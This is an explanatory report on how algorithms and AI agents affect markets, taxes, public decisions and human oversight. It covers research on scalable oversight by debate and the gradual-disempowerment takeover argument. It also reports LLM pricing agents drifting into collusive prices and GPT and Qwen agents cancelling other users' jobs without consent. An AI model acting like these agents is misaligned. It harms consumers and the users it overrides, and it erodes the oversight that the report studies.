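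Researchers have since looked for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for comparing possible targets and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased one in this case. But much larger decisions still depend on past spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) examines the formula that sets payments to private plans in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans account for more than $450 billion a year, and the formula predicts each member's spending from historical data. Spending is a more sensible target here, because the formula has to cover the insurers' costs. The formula can still perpetuate past neglect, because a group on which Medicare spent too little will appear cheap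 to insure.

### Prices that rose without an agreement

Pricing programs can raise prices without anyone telling them to collude. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed this in a simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two competing firms each left their prices to a learning program that kept a table of values, *Q*, estimating how profitable each price would be in the long run, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous round. After each round the program updated one entry:

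*Q* (new) = (1 − α) *Q* + α (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next round).

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ the weight it gives to future profit. From time to time the program tried a price at random. The two programs could not communicate, and each was designed to maximize only its own profit. Their profits still typically ended up 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

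To see why this works, suppose two bottle factories each earn £10,000 a week when both charge a high price and £6,000 when both charge a low one. A factory that undercuts its rival earns £13,000 that week. If the rival retaliates by charging the low price the next week, before both raise their prices again, the undercutter earns £6,000 that week. Its total for the two weeks is £19,000 instead of £20,000. Neither factory gains by cutting its price, so customers keep paying the high price.

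Anyone could read the whole strategy of one of these programs, which isn't true of a neural network. Each firm had 15 possible prices, which made 225 pairs of previous prices, and the strategy was a list of responses, one for each pair. Customers paid more because each program set prices to increase its owner's profit, a goal companies have always had. Competition law is part of the problem because it generally prohibits agreements between firms, but not high prices that they reach independently.

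The simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At ten price changes a day, 500,000 rounds would take about 137 years, so the result did not show that real companies' software would learn to do this. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues looked for evidence in Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly stations adjusted their prices. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, they found that where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had apparently adopted the software and did not change if only one had. The increase began about a year after adoption, which fits with the programs needing time to learn. They could not examine the software, so they could not establish how it kept margins high.

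Language models learn much faster because they start with knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first circulated in 2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on them quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. Opacity matters more here because an inspector has no table of responses to read and cannot predict an agent's behavior from harmless-looking instructions. The inspector can still treat the agent as Ashby treated a black box, by forcing a price cut in a simulated market and watching how its rivals respond.

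Sometimes the problem is the data that competitors share. RealPage, an American company, sold software that recommended rents to landlords using private information from their competitors. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement with the US Department of Justice that would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. The settlement would restrict the software's inputs without requiring anyone to explain how it calculates rents.

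### Taxes learned in a simulation

In *The AI Economist*, Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to pursue a public goal by setting income taxes in a small simulated economy. The simulated workers, who also learned by trial and error, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. The network set a rate for each of seven income brackets and redistributed the revenue equally. In one version, it aimed to maximise equality multiplied by total output. An early report on the project found that this measure was 16% higher than under a leading formula from tax theory.

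The workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years. Suppose, for example, that the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 10% on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in tax. One who delays sales and earns all 200 coins in the second year pays 50. The planner learned alongside the workers, so it could adjust to such tricks, which a formula that assumes fixed behaviour would miss.

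No government adopted these taxes, so the study provides no example of real harm. The planner's goal, to maximize output multiplied by equality, is an obvious possible source of harm. An economy with an output of 100 and an equality score of 0.5 scores 50, while one with an output of 80 and an equality score of 0.7 scores 56. The planner would choose the second, but its higher score doesn't show that people should. The simulation is another possible source, because its workers could not emigrate, retire or vote.

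A parliament could read and debate seven tax rates however the planner arrived at them. The network's opacity would matter when someone asked why a particular rate was so high, because the rate might result from a quirk of the simulation. Seth Karten and colleagues made the simulated population more realistic in *LLM Economist* (2025), in which language models played up to 100 people with backgrounds based on American census data. But a simulation cannot by itself show how real taxpayers would respond.

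### One agent or many

By 2026 people were giving tasks to AI agents that had to share budgets and calendars with other people's agents. Lem had imagined competing machines ruining a whole economy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a milder conflict, in which users wanted different things but could all benefit from a sensible compromise. It compared one agent that served everybody with teams in which each user had their own agent.

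In one task, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate agents, none of which had been assigned to decide which jobs came first, reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

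Two other tasks involved a queue of software changes before a release and urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. For the first, the table shows the value of the changes released as a share of the best possible value. For the second, it shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Task and model | One shared agent | Separate agents | Separate agents with better rules |
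|---|---|---|---|
| Software queue, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Software queue, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 97% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |

Under the better rules for the software queue, the agents had a leader and an order of priority, and had to drop the last change. At the clinic, agents had to book urgent patients for the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. In another task, agents placed group orders before reading their messages. Software that blocked the order until they had read them fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

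The losses therefore came mainly from the rules under which the agents worked together, and the researchers reduced these losses without looking inside any network. This result doesn't support the ministries in *Dialogues*, because the single agent received every request directly, and separate agents with good rules did better. The total score can also hide harm to individuals. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, and runs where this happened usually scored higher.

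Agents built on the same model pose a further problem because they tend to respond to the same information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a shared traffic warning led agents to crowd together. In one mixed group with a high share of agents, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between a facility that could handle six jobs and another that could handle two. With one model, all nine chose the larger facility in each of 24 trials after seeing a record of an earlier success, so they completed six jobs per trial when eight were possible.

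The experimenters also tried giving each agent a private random number and sending those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller facility. If the agents follow this rule, they should complete about 7.4 jobs on average. Whoever writes the rule must know each facility's capacity but does not need to understand the model.

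## Human oversight of automated decisions

A person who supervises a machine improves its results only if she corrects more of its mistakes than she adds of her own. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. If the supervisor corrects half of those errors and wrongly overrules 5% of the good decisions, she removes 50 errors and adds 45. If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors she corrects and *f* the share of its good decisions she overrules, she helps when

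*c* *e* > *f* (1 − *e*).

If the machine is wrong in only 1% of cases, a supervisor does more good than harm only if she is more than 99 times as likely to overrule an error as a good decision. Supervision therefore gets harder as the machine improves, so Lem's controllers might as well obey an adviser that is nearly always right. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If the machine's errors do ten times as much harm as hers, she can raise ten times as many false alarms before her supervision does more harm than good.

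### Errors that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI coding agent. Each person had to deliver six small programs. The agent's code was correct in two of them, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke a written requirement in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

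Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. They were highly confident in 34 of the 43 programs they handed over with a defect. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on these, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones they fixed. A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a correct program in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were much harder than others.

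The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term automation bias for relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice from the machine or, as many of the programmers did, overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Experts also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

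| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions, and no patient's health depended on the ratings, so the effects may be smaller in hospitals. Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those who received answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

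Some evidence also suggests that people check more carefully when the task is part of their job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. The four without it had all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the others had paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* adds that most experiments use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real work.

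### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control-room operators, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine is harder than it looks. Engineers often regard operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever tasks they can and leave operators the rest, including noticing rare faults and taking over when one occurs.

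Even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making the operator write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The operator's skills also fade without practice. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been watching may make it swing around the target, like the overcorrecting device at the bottle factory. He will also have to take over when something is wrong and the process needs unusual treatment. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

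A good automatic controller may hide a fault. For example, it compensates for a slow leak, so the operator sees normal readings until the leak is beyond control. Ashby admired the same property in an automatic pilot that keeps passengers from noticing gusts.

Like Lem, Bainbridge concluded that a person cannot check, in real time, a computer that weighs more factors than he can, and she called the job of checking it "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable, although his employer installed it because his judgement was not good enough.

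Lisanne Bainbridge was more practical than Lem about remedies. She suggested that operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. Computers could make decisions using methods and speeds that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. She argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if such a response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

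### When people overrule the machine

In many studies, human supervisors intervene often but in the wrong cases, whereas automation bias would lead them to intervene too seldom. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received discriminatory advice, and others received advice from a system designed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They often rejected advice, but not because it discriminated. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though the professionals' own prejudices still affected them. Improving the AI system therefore helped more than having a person check its advice.

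The most detailed evidence from real decisions comes from bail courts. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A points system based on facts such as age and previous arrests recommended whether to release each defendant before trial. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

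A fair comparison between a judge and the points system has to hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who releases more people will see more of them commit offences. Suppose a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants. The researchers asked how many would have missed a court date or been arrested again if she had released the 83 with the lowest scores. Some of those 83 were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released. They could do this because the court assigned cases more or less at random.

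Overruling the system raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their exceptions at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the system, and the other 10% did better. Both groups overruled it about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but the successful judges made better use of facts the system left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

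This is strong evidence about prediction, which was the judges' only task under the law. But in sentencing, a judge may have good reason to depart from an accurate score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts? (2026)* reports that judges in Virginia were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. Young offenders are more likely to reoffend, but many people also think they are less to blame.

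*Man and machine (2026)*, a review of research on AI and judges, describes the first randomised trial in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw a risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many wrong predictions as judges who did not see one. The review finds little sign that judges rely too much on such scores. Doctors also gained little from access to a language model in a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. The trial had 50 doctors diagnose written cases. Those with access to the model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

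### Policies that put a person in charge

Many governments have nevertheless made human oversight their main safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

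An agency can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by paying somebody to approve everything. Requiring that the human reviewer have discretion is stronger, but Green found that people usually use discretion badly. None of the seven documents that asked for meaningful involvement defined it, but they suggested that the supervisor must be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green replies that judges could already disagree, that explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and that people give extra weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises.

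Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm, because they make a bad system look safe and shift the blame to the person using it. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before starting.

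Green's criticism of the policies is convincing, but the evidence that people cannot supervise algorithms is more mixed than he suggests. He cites child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of an algorithm's errors, and a tenth of the bail judges made better decisions than the algorithm they used.

### Two public failures

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 a learning program gave applications a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. One of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to a 2021 report by Amnesty International, the officials received no information about why an application had scored high.

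If a parent had received €10,000 and could prove only €900 of the €1,000 she was supposed to contribute, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. Officials believed the law left them no choice, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate was about 26,000 wronged parents, and the state later recognised more than 30,000. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The program did not cause all the harm, because investigators had also pursued whole groups of parents for using a suspected childcare agency. Even an official who doubted the program's score would have had to apply the same penalty.

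Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on simple arithmetic rather than a learning program. From 2015, the government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their yearly income in tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each two-week period.

In an invented example, a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. He then loses his job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. The averaging rule spreads his yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. This reduces his benefit to A$50 and leads to a demand for A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights he was out of work, or A$5,850 in total,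 although he owes nothing.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by asking employers for details. The automated scheme handled about 20,000 a week and left recipients to find old payslips. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Oversight failed even though the machine was transparent. Anyone who can divide by 26 can understand why the rule was wrong, and several people in a position to object did understand it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that such averaging had no legal basis. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts for this reason, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, which continued until November 2019. A royal commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel".

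### What an overseer needs

A person can correct a machine's mistake only if she has information that could reveal it, knows enough to interpret that information, does so before the harm occurs, has the power to reject the decision, and has a better alternative. An overseer who meets each of these five conditions in 80% of cases, independently of the others, corrects only about a third of the machine's mistakes (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

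A human overseer needs information that is independent of the machine's. The successful bail judges had facts that the points system did not use, while the Dutch officials began with an unexplained score. Just seeing the recommendation can affect the overseer's judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who worked without recommendations demanded strong evidence before saying yes, and those who received recommendations demanded less, although both groups performed equally well. Green cites experiments in which people did better if they made a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's advice.

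A supervisor's knowledge of the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Among the people supervising the coding agent, beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. Interpretability research may help specialists who examine a model before anyone uses it, but it may not help a clerk judge a single case.

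Human review of automated decisions takes a lot of time. If an official had spent half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly cases, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 270 full-time staff. In an experiment with 2,784 people that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when correcting them took extra effort. The problem is worse with agents that take long chains of actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* accepts that people cannot approve each action and proposes that they decide at fixed points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is. Checking only the finished work would take less time, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues that this does not reliably catch agents' errors.

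Reviewers need more than the formal power to reject a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* argues that overruling the system must not damage a person's career, as it might if her employer judges her by the number of cases she completes. Reviewers also need the authority to correct the source of an error. The Australian tribunal could cancel one man's debt but could not stop the computer from sending more letters.

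The alternative can be as simple as reading the file again. It is harder to provide when stopping the machine does damage, which was the problem with Lem's safety brake. Bainbridge notes that a plant can shut down automatically if a shutdown is cheap, whereas an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. An office that has dismissed all its caseworkers also has to keep its machine running, because nobody is left to do the work by hand.

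These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Most of the bail judges had additional facts, legal training and full power to decide, yet still made the results worse. Whoever appoints the overseers must therefore also measure whether their corrections are right.

### The law in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

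The word "solely" left a gap, which the EU Court of Justice narrowed in December 2023. A German woman had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally approves or refuses the loan. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible under Article 22, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. National courts must still determine how strongly a bank relies on a score, and a figure such as the 55% in the hiring and lending experiment would not be enough to decide this.

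In February 2025 the Court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complicated formula. The case concerned an Austrian who could not get a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. An explanation gives the person affected a better chance of finding a mistake, but she has to find it herself, after the decision.

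Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard it and stop the machine. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These articles cover knowledge and authority fairly well, but they contain less about time and about what an overseer should do after stopping the system. They also do not require anyone to show that the overseers improve the decisions, which was Green's main demand.

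The rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most of these uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

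Article 14 of the AI Act might not apply to a European system like Robodebt. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A program that divides annual income by 26 would probably not count as AI, although Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply to it.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

None of these laws explains how a person can supervise a machine that does the task better than she can. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges the debate. They hoped a lie would be easier to expose than to tell convincingly.

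Suppose a machine reports how much glass 1,024 factories use in total, and a second machine reports a different total. A human judge cannot check 1,024 sets of records, so she asks both machines for separate totals for each half of the factories. Their figures must differ for at least one half, which she then divides in the same way. After ten divisions one factory is left, and she can expose a false total by checking that factory's records. The method works only if the second machine can and does expose the error, and two machines with the same training may make the same mistake.

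Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for both sides did not help people answer difficult questions about a text they had little time to read. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories, and the judges could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

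Those judges lacked information, which the debaters could supply by quoting. It is harder to help a judge who has all the information but cannot follow the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks in 2024, including mathematics and logic. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked clearly better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but on the other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

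In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. At a 400-point gap, the weaker side successfully oversaw the stronger one 52% of the time in a debate game but only 9% of the time in a war game. These rates fell further as the gap widened.

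Automation bias also affects people who use these methods. *Confirmation bias (2025)* tested human judges who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Simple forms of assistance gave no overall advantage. When the judges researched a question online, they became more confident in the system's answer even if it was wrong.

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers so that researchers can score the judges. A debater can support its case by quoting a line from a story or pointing to a wrong step in a proof. If two machines disagree about what a tax will do to employment in ten years, neither can show the judge a record that settles the question.

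## The gradual transfer of decisions to AI

People can lose control of a society one decision at a time, even if every machine they use has a supervisor. Lem described a slow takeover by advisers whose advice repeatedly proved best. Later writers reached a similar conclusion. The philosopher John Danaher asked whether people can still follow the public decisions they have to obey. In 2025 a group of AI researchers asked whether institutions that no longer need people will keep serving them.

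### Danaher's threat of algocracy

John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), used "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms organise the information used to make decisions and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. He built on the work of the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted algocracy with markets, where prices guide people, and bureaucracies, where rules do. A tax office can become partly algocratic without a computer seizing power if a program chooses whom to audit, even if an official signs every letter.

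Danaher separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect data about people secretly, which is a matter of privacy. The other is that they are opaque, which concerns their right to govern. Even a perfect privacy law would not address their opacity.

A government that can force people to obey needs legitimacy, meaning a rightful claim to its authority. Danaher thinks this depends on both results and procedure. A court that tortured witnesses would not become legitimate by reaching more accurate verdicts, and a respectful procedure that reliably led to disaster would be no better. His argument about algorithms concerns procedure:

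1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher's everyday example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any shelf with space, so a book may end up beside a frying pan. The method reduces waste, and the workers know what it is for, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher expects public decisions to come to depend on algorithms in the same way, starting with algorithms that are easy to understand.

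Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than a program's purpose. If the tax office's program flags someone as a likely evader, she cannot dispute the result knowing only that the program is meant to find evaders. She needs to know which factors it used, though not every line of code. Danaher doubts that governments can easily provide this information, because companies and agencies keep programs secret, learning systems produce rules that nobody wrote, and each new program depends on many older ones.

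Danaher's first premise is too strong. A jury in an English criminal trial gives no reasons for its verdict, yet most people accept its authority. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to them. On this view, a defendant has little to complain about if she knew the evidence against her and can appeal. Danaher could reply that jurors are ordinary citizens, so the public takes part in the verdict even without hearing the reasons. Still, the ability to contest a decision seems to matter more than the ability to follow every step. Robodebt's victims could have followed its arithmetic, but they had to search for old payslips to challenge a debt.

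Danaher considers whether people should resist by blocking or dismantling such systems. He thinks this would be difficult because the technology is everywhere. He also thinks it would often be undesirable. An understaffed tax office, for example, may need a program to find connections between financial records that its officials would miss. Programs might also treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do, although Danaher accepts that the programs can reproduce their designers' biases.

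He then examines four ways to keep both the algorithms and people's participation, ranging from human review to merging people with machines. He doubts that any would work alone, but some combination might. Experiments on oversight have since measured the weaknesses of human review. Merging with a machine would help only if it gave people understanding as well as answers. Someone whose implant supplied the best tax policy might be unable to explain it, just as Lem's jumper cannot write out the equations of his jump.

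### Why institutions have served people

The governments Danaher describes still have reasons to care about their citizens. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken those reasons too, even without a sudden leap in its abilities or a plot by machines.

The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" describes two ways people keep institutions roughly in line with what they want. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to do their work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

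American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, while a person decided what to calculate, but AI may eventually do both.

Companies would then replace people because their competitors did. They can copy an AI system in moments, whereas people need years of training, and employing them means following labour laws and paying social contributions. As workers and employers come to expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive still. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first but collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, good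 wages early on would be a poor guide to later wages.

People could become richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people receive 60 of them. Later it produces 1,000 and people receive 100. They can buy two thirds more, but their share of spending has fallen from 60% to 10%, so producers have less reason to consider what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Now suppose machines compete with people for land and energy, and the prices of both rise tenfold. The 100 units buy only as much land and energy as 10 did before. If people can no longer afford necessities, the disempowerment is absolute.

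The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep harmful ideas in circulation for longer. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. A useful recipe or craft helps the community that adopts it. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it, but AI systems could remove that limit. They could also test many versions of a message and find the most persuasive one faster than people learn to resist it.

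Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for the larger claim, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it fascinating.

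States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and serve as officials, and they have needed most people to obey without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. It would have less reason to do so if it got its taxes from AI companies and used machines as officials and soldiers.

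Oil states offer a partial precedent because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue instead of taxing citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, though later researchers disputed whether oil is the cause. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped create them. But Norway still depends on human workers, soldiers and officials, and in this scenario AI replaces them.

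People can normally use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by electing a government that taxes automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder because all three would weaken together. A company that replaces its workers has more money for lobbying, while the workers have less to give to a union or a party. The company can also pay for AI-written news and entertainment that make automation seem natural. A government that depends on the company's taxes will hesitate to restrict it, so the company can automate further.

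Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. The step from lost influence to extinction is the weakest part of the argument. In the invented economy that produces 1,000 units, giving everyone what they had before would take 60 units, or 6% of output, if prices had not risen. Whoever controlled that wealth could easily afford to support everyone else, but the people who depended on that support could do little if it stopped.

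### Where the argument differs from Lem's

Lem's controllers lose influence because a Coordinator considers too many factors for them to judge its advice. Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of human influence mainly through incentives. A company could replace its payroll clerks with a program that any clerk could check, and it would still need fewer people. Better interpretability would therefore do little for the clerks, though it would help Lem's controllers judge the Coordinator's advice.

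Lem's machines keep working for people's good, but he objects that people no longer choose what that good is. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, argues that institutions may stop working for people's good because they gain nothing from it.

Philonous comes closer in *Dialogues* when he predicts that automatic factories would run out of customers. Such a crisis might at least force a change, but Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that avoids it because companies and machines buy from one another.

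### Objections and replies

The power that workers lose may go to a few rich people who own the machines instead of to AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that power may become concentrated, but they expect the owners to lose control as well, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for anyone to supervise closely. They need Lem's argument about complexity here, because incentives explain why most people might lose influence but not why the owners would.

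Another objection is that people can have political power without doing useful work. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This shows that votes give people some power even when they don't work. But pensioners also have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire. No country has tested whether votes would protect a population in which hardly anyone worked.

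*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in two such scenarios, one of them from *Gradual Disempowerment*. It points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while companies and states still needed many people, that dependence would continue. AI progress over the past two years makes this objection weaker than it would have been in January 2025. The scenario's assumption that voters, unions and courts will react too weakly or too late is easier to challenge.

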